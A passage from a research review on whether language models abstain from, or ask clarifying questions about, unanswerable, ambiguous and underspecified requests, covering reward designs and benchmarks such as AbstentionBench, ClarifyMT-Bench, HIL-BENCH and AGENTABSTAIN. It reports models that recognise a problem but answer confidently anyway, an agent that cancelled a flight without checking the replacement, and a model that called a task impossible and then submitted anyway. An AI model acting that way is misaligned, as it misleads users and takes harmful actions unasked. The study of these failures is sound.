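| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 0% → 1% |

The smallest model's average refusal rate hardly changed until 30% of its training problems were unanswerable, when it rose to about 90%. Making 1% of the problems unanswerable had little effect on any of the models.

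The remedy somewhat reduced accuracy on answerable problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 90% to 85% on GSM8K and stayed at 72% on MATH-500, a harder set. The largest drops, up to 10 percentage points, were on a set of only 40 competition problems. Accuracy fell further when a larger share of the training problems was unanswerable. Llama averaged 25% across the answerable sets when half of its training problems were unanswerable, compared with 36% when none were.

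This scheme avoids the trouble with a fixed credit because it rewards declining only on problems where declining is right, but someone has to know which problems those are. Two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's alterations by hand and judged 13% of them faulty. Real requests would be harder to label because the wording alone may not reveal the ambiguity, as with the customer file.

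The SelfAware results are also less impressive than they look, because the test included no answerable factual questions. A model that refused every factual question would have scored 100%. Song and colleagues take the results as a sign that the models learned to recognise the limits of their own knowledge, since the training had contained only mathematics. The mathematical results are better evidence of this, because the same models still solved most of the answerable problems they had solved before.

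Most importantly, the remedy teaches models to abstain rather than ask for missing information. The evaluation counted a refusal only if the final answer was "I don't know", so a model that asked whether the numbers on the blackboard began with 1 would have failed, even though that question would have been the best reply to someone who forgot to mention it. *Abstain-R1* (2026) comes a little closer to rewarding such a question. On unanswerable problems, it gives a reward of 0.3 for abstaining and another 0.7 if the model also correctly identifies what is missing.

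### Do other models show the same effect?

AbstentionBench appeared a month after the hallucination tax paper and tested much more broadly, with 20 models and 20 datasets. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, with the instruction-following models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They abstained less even in mathematics and science, where developers had concentrated the reasoning training.

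That figure is weaker evidence about rewards than it seems, because the two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, learned by imitating another model's worked solutions, without a checker scoring their own attempts. They may have picked up the habit of always answering from the model they imitated, which had been trained with reinforcement learning, but the comparison can't show that.

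Tülu 3, a family of open models, provides more direct evidence because its developers released a version after each stage of training. Kirichenko and colleagues found that supervised training on example replies, followed by preference training, mostly increased the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. Abstention then got worse after the next stage, RLVR. They hypothesize that the clear-cut reward was responsible. It may not be the only cause, because on questions with missing context, the kind closest to an underspecified task, abstention had already dropped sharply during supervised training. They think the training data may have contained too few such questions.

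The reasoning models often detected the problem but still answered definitively, with more expressions of uncertainty in their working than in their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models internally recognise when a problem can't be solved but fail to say so. This is consistent with a reward that depends only on the final answer, which gives a model no reason to act on its uncertainty. Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed flat on one set of mathematics problems and fell on another.

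Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, repeated the comparison on six newer pairs of models, with up to 32 billion parameters. The researchers told the models in the prompt that information might be missing and to abstain if it was. The reasoning versions were still worse at abstaining than at answering, while the ordinary versions were generally better at abstaining. The reasoning models also abstained less accurately than the 83 people whose answers the researchers analysed. These models typically mentioned the missing information within the first quarter of their working, then kept reasoning.

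The researchers' response was a reward, called SURE, for stopping in time:

r = 0.5 + 0.5 × accuracy − 0.5 × (n − k) / n

Accuracy is 1 if the model answers correctly or rightly abstains, and 0 otherwise. The number of sentences in the model's working is n, and k is the position of the first one that mentions missing information, as judged by another language model. A model that first mentions the missing information in sentence 10 and rightly abstains after sentence 40 gets 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.375 = 0.625. It would have got 1 if it had stopped and abstained after sentence 10.

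Tsvilodub and colleagues used SURE to train three models with about 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average and the models' reasoning became 44% shorter, while accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 percentage points. They also trained the same models with two simpler rewards, one for accuracy alone and one for accuracy minus a penalty for length. Both also improved abstention, but accuracy on answerable questions fell by 2 points with the accuracy-only reward and by 9 with the length penalty.

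The newer work is consistent with the earlier conclusion, and its accuracy-only result strengthens it. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, and the accuracy reward gave credit for abstaining on those. With that mix, a single-turn reward of 1 or 0 improved abstention, as it had for Song and colleagues. Rewarding efficient reasoning mainly saved time. The most important factor is whether training includes tasks where the model can earn the reward by doing something other than answering.

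These findings have limits. Tsvilodub and colleagues drew their training and test questions from the same two benchmarks, so the gains may be smaller on unfamiliar material. These researchers trained only small models, and the leading companies publish little about the rewards they use to train theirs. None of the experiments let the model ask a question and use the reply.

### Preference data has a similar problem

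Rewards based on human judgement can also favour guessing. An annotator, a person paid to compare replies, might see the customer request with two responses. One is a finished function that matches on name and postal address, and the other is a question about which kind of match the user wants. The function would look more helpful to the annotator, who has no mailing to send and won't see what happens next.

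Suppose annotators choose the function in 80% of such comparisons. The usual reward model sets the difference between two scores equal to the log-odds of the choice, so it learns to score the function ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 higher than the question. A language model trained on those scores will learn to write the function instead of asking the question. Labels based on the rest of the conversation could change this result, but early preference datasets mostly compared single replies.

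Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024) make this argument in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*. They add that annotators may want different things from users, and may like long replies that cover every possibility because they don't have to act on them. They present all of this as conjecture. They had no access to the data behind GPT-4, the model they tested, and did not train a model to check.

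They did show that GPT-4 seldom asked clarifying questions. They gave 600 requests from a public collection of chatbot conversations to a language model, which classified more than 23% as lacking something important. GPT-4 mostly answered even those directly. In a second experiment, a simulated user wanted a film that met up to four conditions but didn't mention all of them. Starting with a few questions had no value in the first turn, because it produced no recommendation. After the user answered, it led to better recommendations than answering immediately did, especially when the first request had been very vague. A judge who saw only the first turn would have missed this benefit. However, the simulated user always cooperated, and real users may not.

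Shaikh and colleagues came closer to testing the cause. They measured how seldom GPT-3.5 checked its understanding, then trained an open model, Mistral 7B, and saved ten versions during supervised training and ten more during DPO. They tested whether each version asked for clarification, asked follow-up questions and acknowledged what it had heard at the same points as people giving emotional support. Supervised training made no clear difference, but agreement with people fell on all three behaviors as DPO continued, with a correlation of −0.78 for clarification. It is less clear whether DPO changed how often the model asked. The final DPO version asked for clarification in 0.93% of its replies and the supervised version in 0.47%, a difference well within the margin of error.

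UltraFeedback, the preference dataset they used for DPO, had the expected bias. A question appeared in 13.8% of the preferred replies and 18.4% of the rejected ones. The count includes every kind of question, even a polite offer of more help. More importantly, the preferences are synthetic, so the difference isn't evidence of what human annotators like.

Better evidence that training on human preferences can make a model check its understanding less often comes from a set of Llama 7B models that other researchers had trained on real human feedback. Preference training reduced these models' clarifications, follow-up questions and acknowledgements by an average of 7% with PPO and 12% with DPO, and their agreement with people fell by about 40%. These results don't show that judging one reply at a time was the reason, because nobody trained a matching model on judgements of whole conversations.

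These models are old, so the results are mainly useful for suggesting how the habit may have begun. Shaikh and colleagues also told GPT-3.5 to ask more follow-up questions. The share of its replies that included one rose from 11% to 42%, well above the human rate of 28%, but the model was only slightly better at asking them where a person would have.

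## Do models notice ambiguous questions, and do they ask about them?

A model that answers an ambiguous question without comment may have missed the ambiguity, or noticed it and answered anyway. If it noticed, it may only need a reward that stops penalising questions. If it didn't, it also has to learn which requests have several readings, which is probably harder to teach. Researchers have mostly studied ambiguity with short factual questions, because they can list the possible answers in advance.

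### How datasets represent ambiguity

Much of this work uses AmbigQA, a dataset from 2020. Its creators took questions from an existing collection of Google searches and found that more than half had several plausible answers. For each of those, annotators wrote one rewrite per reading and gave the answer to each rewrite. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, reproduce the item "When did the Simpsons first air on television?", which has two readings:

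| What the rewrite specifies | Answer |
|---|---|
| The animated short | April 19, 1987 |
| The prime-time show | December 17, 1989 |

A clear question, such as "What is the greek word for city state?", has a single answer (polis). The format records what a question could mean, but not what the person who typed it wanted or whether they would have minded being asked to clarify.

*ASQA* (2022) favours replies that give several answers at once. According to *Tree of Clarifications* (2023), it pairs 6,316 of AmbigQA's ambiguous questions with long answers that cover the different readings. To score a model's reply, a second model reads it and tries to answer every rewrite from it. The accuracy of those answers is called Disambig-F1, and the final score combines it with ROUGE-L, a measure of how closely the wording matches a reference answer:

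DR = √(Disambig-F1 × ROUGE-L)

A reply that gives only the 1989 date answers one of the two rewrites of the Simpsons question and loses about half of its Disambig-F1. A clarifying question contains neither date, so it scores close to zero, as it would under any other single-turn reward.

ClariQ, also from 2020, contains clarifying questions and answers that crowd workers provided for one-turn requests, according to *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026). Researchers can compare a system's questions with these human ones.

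*CLAMBER* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024) tests both whether models notice ambiguity and whether they ask about it, using about 12,000 queries in eight categories. One query asks how many goals Argentina scored in the World Cup, without naming the year. A model first classifies each query as ambiguous or not, and the researchers score its accuracy. It then writes a clarifying question, which the researchers compare with a reference question by similarity of meaning and human judges mark as helpful or unhelpful. The benchmark also counts a query as ambiguous if it mentions an invented entity that no model could know, which mixes ambiguity with missing knowledge. In the results, which are now dated, the 2023 version of ChatGPT classified 54% of queries correctly, and about half of its questions were helpful. The smaller models tended to classify most queries as ambiguous, including clear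 ones, a tendency that also appears in later work.

### Noticing without asking

Su and Cardie drew 1,000 questions at random from AmbigQA, which labels 575 of them as ambiguous and 425 as clear. They gave every question to ten models in two tests. In the first, they asked the model to answer the question, and a judge model, GPT-5-nano, recorded whether the reply contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question. In the second, they asked the model whether the question was ambiguous. The table shows the results for models working from memory.

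| Model | Called ambiguous, of the ambiguous questions | Called ambiguous, of the clear questions | Asked about, of the ambiguous questions | Asked about, of the clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2% | 60.5% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.3% | 49.2% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
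| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2% | 41.4% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0% | 63.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

Eight of the ten models recognised between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous questions, but none asked about more than 5% of them. GPT-4o called about 460 of the 575 ambiguous and asked clarifying questions about three. The models also rarely refused to answer. Su and Cardie suspect the cause is training that rewards replies annotators rate as helpful. Their experiment doesn't test this explanation, but the explanation fits the evidence on single-turn rewards.

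The word "knowing" in the paper's title overstates the result, because most of the models also called a large share of the clear questions ambiguous, including 62% for GPT-4o. A model that labelled questions at random would flag ambiguous and clear questions equally often, so the difference between the two rates is a better measure of what a model notices. The difference is 18 percentage points for GPT-4o, 24 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the largest), and less than 2 for Qwen2.5-14B, with an average of about 12 across all ten models. GPT-4o also called 65% of the rewrites ambiguous, although annotators had written each one to have only one reading.

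The prompt may have encouraged this. Its definition of an ambiguous question included any that "could refer to different entities, time periods, or contexts", and a reader who looks hard enough can find such ambiguity in almost any short question.

The models rarely asked for clarification, and when they did, the question was not always ambiguous. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked most often, but it did so slightly more often for clear questions than for ambiguous ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more selective, asking for clarification on 13 of the 575 ambiguous questions and one of the 425 clear ones.

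### What retrieved passages change

Many chatbots look up documents before they answer, so Su and Cardie repeated both tests with Wikipedia passages retrieved for each question. The models' average accuracy rose from 54% to 67% on clear questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones, but they asked for clarification even less often. On ambiguous questions, the share of the time Haiku asked fell from 4.9% to 2.4%, and Sonnet's from 2.3% to 0.3%.

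In the judgement test, GPT-4o recognised 80% of the ambiguous questions without passages but only 62% with them. Su and Cardie think that passages make a question seem answerable, whether or not it still has several readings. For example, if the passage about *The Simpsons* mentions only the 1989 date, the model has what looks like the answer and no reminder of the earlier short.

However, it also called fewer clear questions ambiguous, 36% instead of 62%. The gap between its rates for ambiguous and clear questions therefore grew from 18 points to 27, and the average gap across the ten models grew from about 12 to 21. Su and Cardie see little benefit from the passages in this test, but by this measure the models got better at telling the two kinds of question apart, even though they asked about them less. This is possibly because AmbigQA's labels are also based on what Wikipedia supports.

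### How much the result depends on the test

Su and Cardie told the models to answer each question directly, and a model that follows this instruction won't ask anything. They also had no category for replies that cover both readings, so "1987 as a short, 1989 as a series" counts as a plain answer. For a trivia question, such a reply is probably better than asking, since the user can read it in a second. The experiment therefore shows that these models rarely ask, but not that they made a silent assumption whenever they didn't ask.

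Some of AmbigQA's labels are also wrong. Lee and colleagues call a question ambiguous only if its valid answers can't all be true under one reading. "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous because the answer is Tbilisi for the country and Atlanta for the American state. "Where is the Colosseum?" isn't, because Rome, Italy and Europe are all correct at once. When they checked 1,679 AmbigQA questions against this rule, they changed 206 labels from ambiguous to clear, about a third of those originally labeled ambiguous. One of these questions is about where the oldest bristlecone pine is, and its supposedly competing answers are a peak, a state and a country that all contain the same tree.

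If a third of the 575 ambiguous questions needed no clarification, the asking rates in the table make the models look slightly worse than they are. But even if all of Haiku's clarifying questions in this group had been about the really ambiguous items, it would have asked about fewer than 8% of them. Faulty labels also don't explain why the models flagged so many clear questions, because Lee and colleagues changed only 15 labels from clear to ambiguous. However, they left out questions whose answers change over time, about a sixth of their original sample, and a model could reasonably call some of those ambiguous.

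A bigger limitation is that all ten models date from 2025 or earlier. (The text names Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku, but one results table lists the 4.5 versions, so it isn't certain which Su and Cardie tested.) Claude 4.5 Sonnet showed a similar gap between noticing a problem and mentioning it in the results on contradictory instructions described earlier.

In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, as agents that could change things in simulated systems. Their automated pipeline generated 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one version is fine to carry out, and the other contains a single change, such as a missing detail or an ambiguous action, that should make the agent refuse or ask. A model gets credit only if it handles both versions correctly, so always asking scores zero and acting at random scores at most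 25%. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and 13 of the 17 scored below 50%. Some agents cancelled a flight before checking whether the replacement the user wanted existed. The test differs from Su and Cardie's experiment in that it counts refusals as well as questions and covers problems such as broken tools, but it suggests that newer models still have trouble recognising when to hold back.

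### What happens in longer conversations

*ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gave models an explicit choice between asking and answering. It used 1,020 ambiguous requests, such as "Help me write a report" and "Please tell me about the seal", many of them written by language models. For each request, a simulated user responded to the clarifying question in six different ways: with a precise answer, a vague answer, an off-topic answer, a contradiction, a false statement or a refusal to answer. This produced 6,120 conversations of two or three turns.

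The benchmark has one correct action at every turn. The model should first ask about the original request. It should then answer if the user replies precisely or refuses to clarify, and ask again in the other four cases. The table shows how often five of the ten models chose the correct action.

| Model | First request (should ask) | After a precise reply (should answer) | After a vague reply (should ask) | After a refusal (should answer) |
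|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 69% | 82% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 37% | 95% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89% | 49% | 96% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83% | 70% | 85% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87% | 97% | 37% | 73% |

The first column is very different from Su and Cardie's results. GPT-4.1 asked about 78% of these requests but only 0.3% of Su and Cardie's ambiguous questions. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rates were 87% and 0.3%. The prompt can't account for the whole gap, because the requests differ too, and "Help me write a report" is more obviously incomplete than a question about *The Simpsons*. But a difference this large makes it hard to treat the 5% ceiling as a fixed property of the models, since they can ask when they are told that asking is an option.

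After asking one question, several models kept asking when they should have answered. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked again in 63% of the cases where the user had just given a precise reply, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 85% of the cases where the user had declined to clarify. After the user's first reply, the ten models were on average more likely to ask when they should have answered than to answer when they should have asked. They made the right choice 73% to 83% of the time when they should have asked, depending on the kind of reply, but when they should have answered, they did so only 66% of the time after a precise reply and 44% after a refusal. Luo and colleagues conclude that models tend to answer too early, which is true of Qwen2.5-7B but not of the ten-model average at this stage.

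The benchmark may exaggerate it, though. A precise reply supplies only the detail the model asked about, and a request for help with a report leaves out many details. If the user has named the topic, a second question about length or audience might be sensible, but the benchmark counts it as a mistake. Luo and colleagues did not mark which details each request needs, because doing so for open-ended requests would have been costly and often debatable. The case is clearer when the user refuses to say more, and the models did worse there.

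Luo and colleagues also report that performance declines as a conversation goes on, with the average over the ten models falling from 77% at the first turn to 54% at the second and 49% at the third. These figures appear to count a later decision as correct only if the earlier ones were correct too. For instance, Llama 3.1 8B was right 53.4% of the time at the first turn and 71.2% of the time when judged on its second decision alone. Multiplying the two gives 38.0%, exactly its reported score for the second turn, and the other nine models fit the same pattern to within about a percentage point. At least some of the decline therefore comes from this scoring method, which can lower a model's score at each turn even if the model gets no worse at deciding.

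A more elaborate prompt has the model list which details are known, missing or contradictory, then guess which of six kinds of user it is talking to before it decides. This raised Llama 3.1 8B from 71% to 88% on the second decision and Qwen2.5-7B from 58% to 88%. Luo and colleagues used the same six kinds of user to build the test, so the gain would probably be smaller with real users, who aren't limited to those kinds.

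### Does ambiguity depend on the model?

All of these tests treat ambiguity as a property of the question. In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) argue that it also depends on which model is answering. Their example is "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. A model that knows only the 2016 film has just one answer to consider.

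Tang and colleagues therefore define two sets of answers. W(x) contains every correct answer to a question x, much like the set of valid solutions in the formal definition of ambiguity given earlier. M(x) contains the members of W(x) that a given model can produce. They call the size of W(x) the question's world ambiguity and the size of M(x) its model ambiguity. They propose that a model should abstain if M(x) is empty, answer if it has one member and ask if it has two or more.

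A developer can't read M(x) directly, so they estimate it with a method called CircleClar:

1. The model lists all the plausible answers to the question, six times over.
2. For each answer on the combined list, it writes a more specific question to which that would be the only answer.
3. It answers the new question ten times. CircleClar keeps the original answer if it is the most common result and comes back at least 60% of the time.

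If its answer was Scarlett Johansson, the model might write the question "Who voiced the snake in the 2016 film The Jungle Book?" and then check whether it gives her name again. An invented answer is less likely to come up again, though a model that is consistently wrong will pass this check.

The researchers tested this on 100 questions, nearly all from AmbigQA, after correcting the questions' labels. For example, AmbigQA had labeled "What is the latest version of iPhone software?" as ambiguous because an annotator wrote separate rewrites for different years. With GPT-5.4-mini, CircleClar's estimates had an F1 score of 74 out of 100, compared with 59 for asking the model once for a list. With GPT-5.5 the scores were nearly equal, at 69 and 68, so the extra steps matter less for a stronger model. Larger models could generally produce more of the correct answers, but even the strongest one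 fell well short of the full set.

This gives one explanation, unrelated to rewards, for why a model doesn't ask. It can't ask which film the user means if it has learned about only one. It is less convincing as a rule for what the model should do, because a user who meant the 1967 film still gets the wrong name, and a developer who scored the model by M(x) would count that reply as good behaviour. Lee and colleagues also object to model-relative definitions on practical grounds, since the labels would change with every new model or update.

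The rule also doesn't account for models that know a reading exists but not its answer. Suppose a model knows that there are two films but only who voiced the snake in the 2016 one, and the user is equally likely to mean either. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −L, "I don't know" scores 0, and asking a question subtracts c. Answering "Scarlett Johansson" scores 0.5 − 0.5L on average. If the model asks, it can answer when the user means the 2016 film and admit that it doesn't know when the user means the 1967 one, for an average of 0.5 − c. Asking is better than answering whenever c is less than 0.5L, but under the rule the model should answer because M(x) has only one member. If the model can search the web after the user replies, asking scores up to 1 − c, which strengthens the case for asking.

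Tang and colleagues acknowledge that M(x) leaves out readings that a model recognises but can't answer, and they suggest measuring recognition and answering separately. Recognition matters more for deciding whether to ask. A question has the same number of readings whichever model sees it, but a model can ask only about the ones it recognises. How much the user's reply helps then depends on how well the model can answer the clarified question.

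## Do coding agents ask when their instructions are incomplete?

A coding agent can often look for a missing detail before asking the user, by opening the project's files, running the program and reading the error messages. A wrong guess can also do more harm than in a short factual answer, because the agent may take dozens of further steps that depend on it. A good agent therefore has to decide whether something important is missing and, if so, whether it can find it without asking.

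### How the tests work

Most tests of this ability start with a coding task that has a complete description and a set of unit tests. Researchers remove part of the description and give the full version to a simulated user. With the customer file, the full instruction might be "Remove duplicate customers, counting rows with the same email address as one customer". The shortened one would be just "Remove duplicate customers". Each agent then attempts the task in three conditions:

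1. with the full instruction
2. with the shortened instruction and nobody to ask
3. with the shortened instruction and a simulated user who answers questions

Suppose an agent passes 80% of the tasks in the first condition, 30% in the second and 60% in the third. The missing information lowers its pass rate by 50 percentage points and asking questions raises it by 30, so the agent recovers 60% of the loss. It loses the other 20 points because it doesn't ask for something it needs or doesn't use the answer properly. The unit tests are the same in each condition, so the difficulty of the programming can't explain the differences.

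*AM-Bench* (2026) has six shortened versions of a task. In each version, the goal, the context or a constraint is either ambiguous or missing.

The design assumes that the original description was complete. *TestJack* (2026), an audit of coding benchmarks, classifies the prompts for 29 of the 113 tasks in the DeepSWE benchmark as underspecified. Each leaves out at least one requirement that most of the models able to pass the task ignored. If the original description also has gaps, the comparison understates how much a good question could help.

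### What agents gain when they have to ask

Vijayvargiya and colleagues ran an early large test of this kind. They took 500 issues (bug reports and similar requests from 12 public Python projects) from SWE-bench Verified, a collection from which human reviewers had already removed unclear items. They then had GPT-4o shorten each issue, mostly by cutting code snippets and error messages.

All six models solved significantly more of the shortened issues when they could question the simulated user. The largest relative improvement was 74%, which would raise an agent's success rate from 20% to about 35%, for example. When it could ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89% as many issues as it did with the full descriptions, compared with 59% for DeepSeek-V2 and 54% for Llama 3.1 70B.

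The researchers required the agents to interact with the user, so these results don't show whether agents choose to ask. Without that requirement, the agents did not interact with the user on most issues.

In the third condition, unlike the first, the agent could also find out which files needed changing, because the simulated user knew this even though the issue didn't say it. Claude Sonnet 3.5 asked for these file locations on 9% of the issues and solved 60% of those, compared with 38% of the rest. The agent chose when to ask, so the file locations may not have caused the whole difference. Qwen 3 Coder solved slightly fewer issues after learning the locations, and often searched the code anyway until it found the same files.

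### Do agents ask when they have a choice?

In a second experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues randomly gave each agent either the full or the shortened version of an issue and made questions optional. They tried three prompts. The first told the agent that it could ask if anything was unclear, the second that it should check that it had all the necessary information, and the third that asking was critical to success. The table shows how often each model asked questions on shortened issues (before the slash) and full issues (after it).

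| Model | May ask | Should check first | Asking is critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% / 8% | 58% / 10% | 82% / 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% / 0% | 91% / 24% | 90% / 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% / 0% | 10% / 2% | 34% / 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% / 30% | 17% / 8% | 6% / 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% / 46% | 91% / 95% | 94% / 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4 was the best at telling full issues from shortened ones. Llama asked about both equally often, so its questions aren't evidence that it noticed missing information. Qwen 3 Coder never asked unless the prompt required interaction, in which case it averaged six questions per issue.

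As with the factual questions, the wording of the prompt had a large effect. Claude Sonnet 3.5 went from 19% to 91% on the same kind of issue when the wording changed, while DeepSeek-V2 asked less often as the prompts encouraged questions more strongly.

The researchers counted only questions in an agent's first three turns, because models that didn't engage early rarely did so later. They would therefore count an agent as silent if it read the code for ten steps and then asked a good question.

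Other benchmarks give stronger hints. The prompt in *LHAW* tells agents that the task may be missing critical information and that an automatic grader will look for exact answers, then lets them decide whether to ask. Real users rarely say that their request may be incomplete, so agents probably ask less in ordinary use than with such a prompt.

A separate agent that looks for gaps in the instructions can improve decisions about when to ask, without retraining the model. Edwards and Schuster tested this in *Ask or Assume?* (2026), using Claude Sonnet 4.5 on underspecified versions of SWE-bench Verified issues. The two-agent system resolved 69.4% of the issues, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that did everything. It also asked few questions on simple issues and more on complex ones. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that methods like this one, which let the model decide whether to ask, still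 miss many necessary questions. Its method first collects a wide range of possible questions, then keeps those whose answers would change what the program does. On a set of ambiguous programming problems, it found more of the necessary questions than the coding tools Claude Code and OpenHands did with the same model.

### Gaps that appear during the work

HIL-BENCH, published by Trinh and colleagues in April 2026, tests agents on gaps they mostly discover after starting work, whereas a shortened bug report looks incomplete from the start. Annotators took 150 software tasks and 150 database tasks from existing benchmarks and planted three to five blockers in each, for a total of 1,131. Of these, 42% are missing information, 36% are ambiguous requests and 22% are contradictions.

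The annotators kept a blocker only if an agent couldn't reasonably guess the answer or find it in the files. For example, the number of times a program should retry a failed connection doesn't qualify, because many programmers would choose three. A task also had to be one that models passed no more than 5% of the time with nobody to ask, and that at least one model passed close to 90% of the time once it had all the answers.

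The agent can ask questions through a tool called ask_human, which uses a language model to compare each question with a list of the task's blockers. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns the missing detail. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". A question that is too general gets no useful answer, and a question that covers several blockers resolves at most one.

The benchmark's main score, Ask-F1, combines two measures:

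precision = relevant questions / all questions asked

recall = blockers resolved / all blockers in the task

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This is meant to stop an agent from scoring well by asking about everything. Suppose a task has five blockers and an agent resolves four of them by asking 50 questions. Its recall is 80%, but its precision is only 4/50 = 8%, so

Ask-F1 = 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88 = 14.5%

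If it had resolved the same four with five questions, it would have scored 80%.

The formula's penalty for asking questions doesn't depend on how much they burden the user or how much harm a mistake would do. An agent that asks one good question and guesses the other four details has a precision of 100% and a recall of 20%, for a score of 33%, more than twice that of the agent that asks 50 questions and learns four of the five details. That ranking seems fair for a prototype, but many users would rather answer the extra questions if the program is going to delete customer records.

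The table gives the results for the four models in the main experiment. A model passes a task if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Tasks and model | Passed with full information | Passed when it could ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database: GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| Database: GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
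| Database: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Database: Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Software: GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| Software: GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Software: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Software: Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

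Every model lost more than half of its passes, and nearly all of them on software tasks. This is partly because an agent passes only if it resolves every blocker. An agent that resolves each of four blockers with a probability of 0.6 will resolve all four in 0.6⁴ = 13% of attempts. A real client might accept a program with three details right and ask for the fourth to be fixed.

The models also asked different numbers of questions. GPT-5.3-Codex averaged one question per database task, though each task had about four blockers. Gemini averaged 6.6 on the same tasks, but nearly two-thirds were irrelevant. Claude asked between four and five questions on both kinds of task, but only half as many were useful on software tasks as on database tasks. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models know so much about common programming practice that they make a standard choice even when the task needs something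 else.

### How the failures differ

Trinh and colleagues also used a language model to classify more than 3,600 failed runs, and they conclude that each model family fails in its own way.

The GPT models mostly acted on wrong beliefs. They noticed gaps so rarely that being able to ask made little difference. In one run, GPT-5.4 built its query on the column economic_resilience even though, according to the documentation, that column did not exist in the production database. In another, the model searched for badges of any kind when the task was to find mentorship badges.

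Claude Opus 4.6 was more likely to notice that something was wrong. It explored at length, using two to five times as many tokens as the other models, and was the only one to state that a database task was impossible before submitting an answer anyway. The researchers found that it did this in 45% of one class of failure, but that is only nine of 20 runs, and Claude had nobody to ask in any of them. When it could ask, the figure was eight of 20, which is better evidence that noticing a problem doesn't lead it to seek help.

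Gemini 3.1 Pro changed the most on database tasks when it could ask questions. Without a tool for asking, 28 of its 50 tool-use failures came from never running the decisive command, compared with three of 17 when it could ask. Trinh and colleagues emphasise that commands with wrong details rose from 38% of these failures to 82%, but their number fell from 19 to 14. If the researchers classified similar numbers of runs in each condition, asking seems to have led Gemini to run the decisive command more often without producing more commands with wrong details.

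These profiles were much less distinct on software tasks, where all the models tended to fail in similar ways. The kind of task may therefore matter more than it would if each model family had a fixed character.

Newer models have done better. When it could ask questions, GPT-5.5 passed 32% of the software tasks, compared with 1% for GPT-5.4, and resolved 55% of the blockers. It passed 27% of the database tasks, while Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 each passed 39%. Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model with rewards based on the blocker list, and it asked better questions and passed more tasks.

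### Can agents tell complete tasks from incomplete ones?

Every HIL-BENCH task has at least three blockers, so the benchmark has no tasks where an agent should ask nothing. AGENTABSTAIN, by Liu and colleagues, pairs tasks that an agent should carry out with tasks where it should refuse or ask, though it covers tool-using agents in general and only part of the work is coding. On average, the models handled 80.6% of the first kind correctly, but only 59.1% of the second. Gemini 3 Flash had the widest gap, at 91.7% and 43.6%. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at refusing or asking (79.0%) than at acting (76.5%).

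On tasks that should have stopped them, the agents' final replies declined or asked about as often when the task involved an action such as sending an email or deleting a file (63%) as when it involved only looking something up (62%). A model that weighed the harm of a mistake would hold back more often when it was about to change something. In the scenarios where the reason to stop emerged during the work, 74% of the failures came after a tool had already returned the relevant information.

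*Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell et al., 2026) used a similar pairing for data analysis tasks, in which an agent trains a statistical model to predict one column of a table. The researchers made 51 tasks ambiguous about which column to predict. One original instruction was to predict the number of bicycles rented, in a column called "count". They renamed that column "val_1", added an artificial column called "val_2" with the same spread of values, and told the agent to "predict value". In another 61 tasks, they removed the scoring metric from the instructions, so an agent might submit yes-or-no answers when the scoring calls for probabilities.

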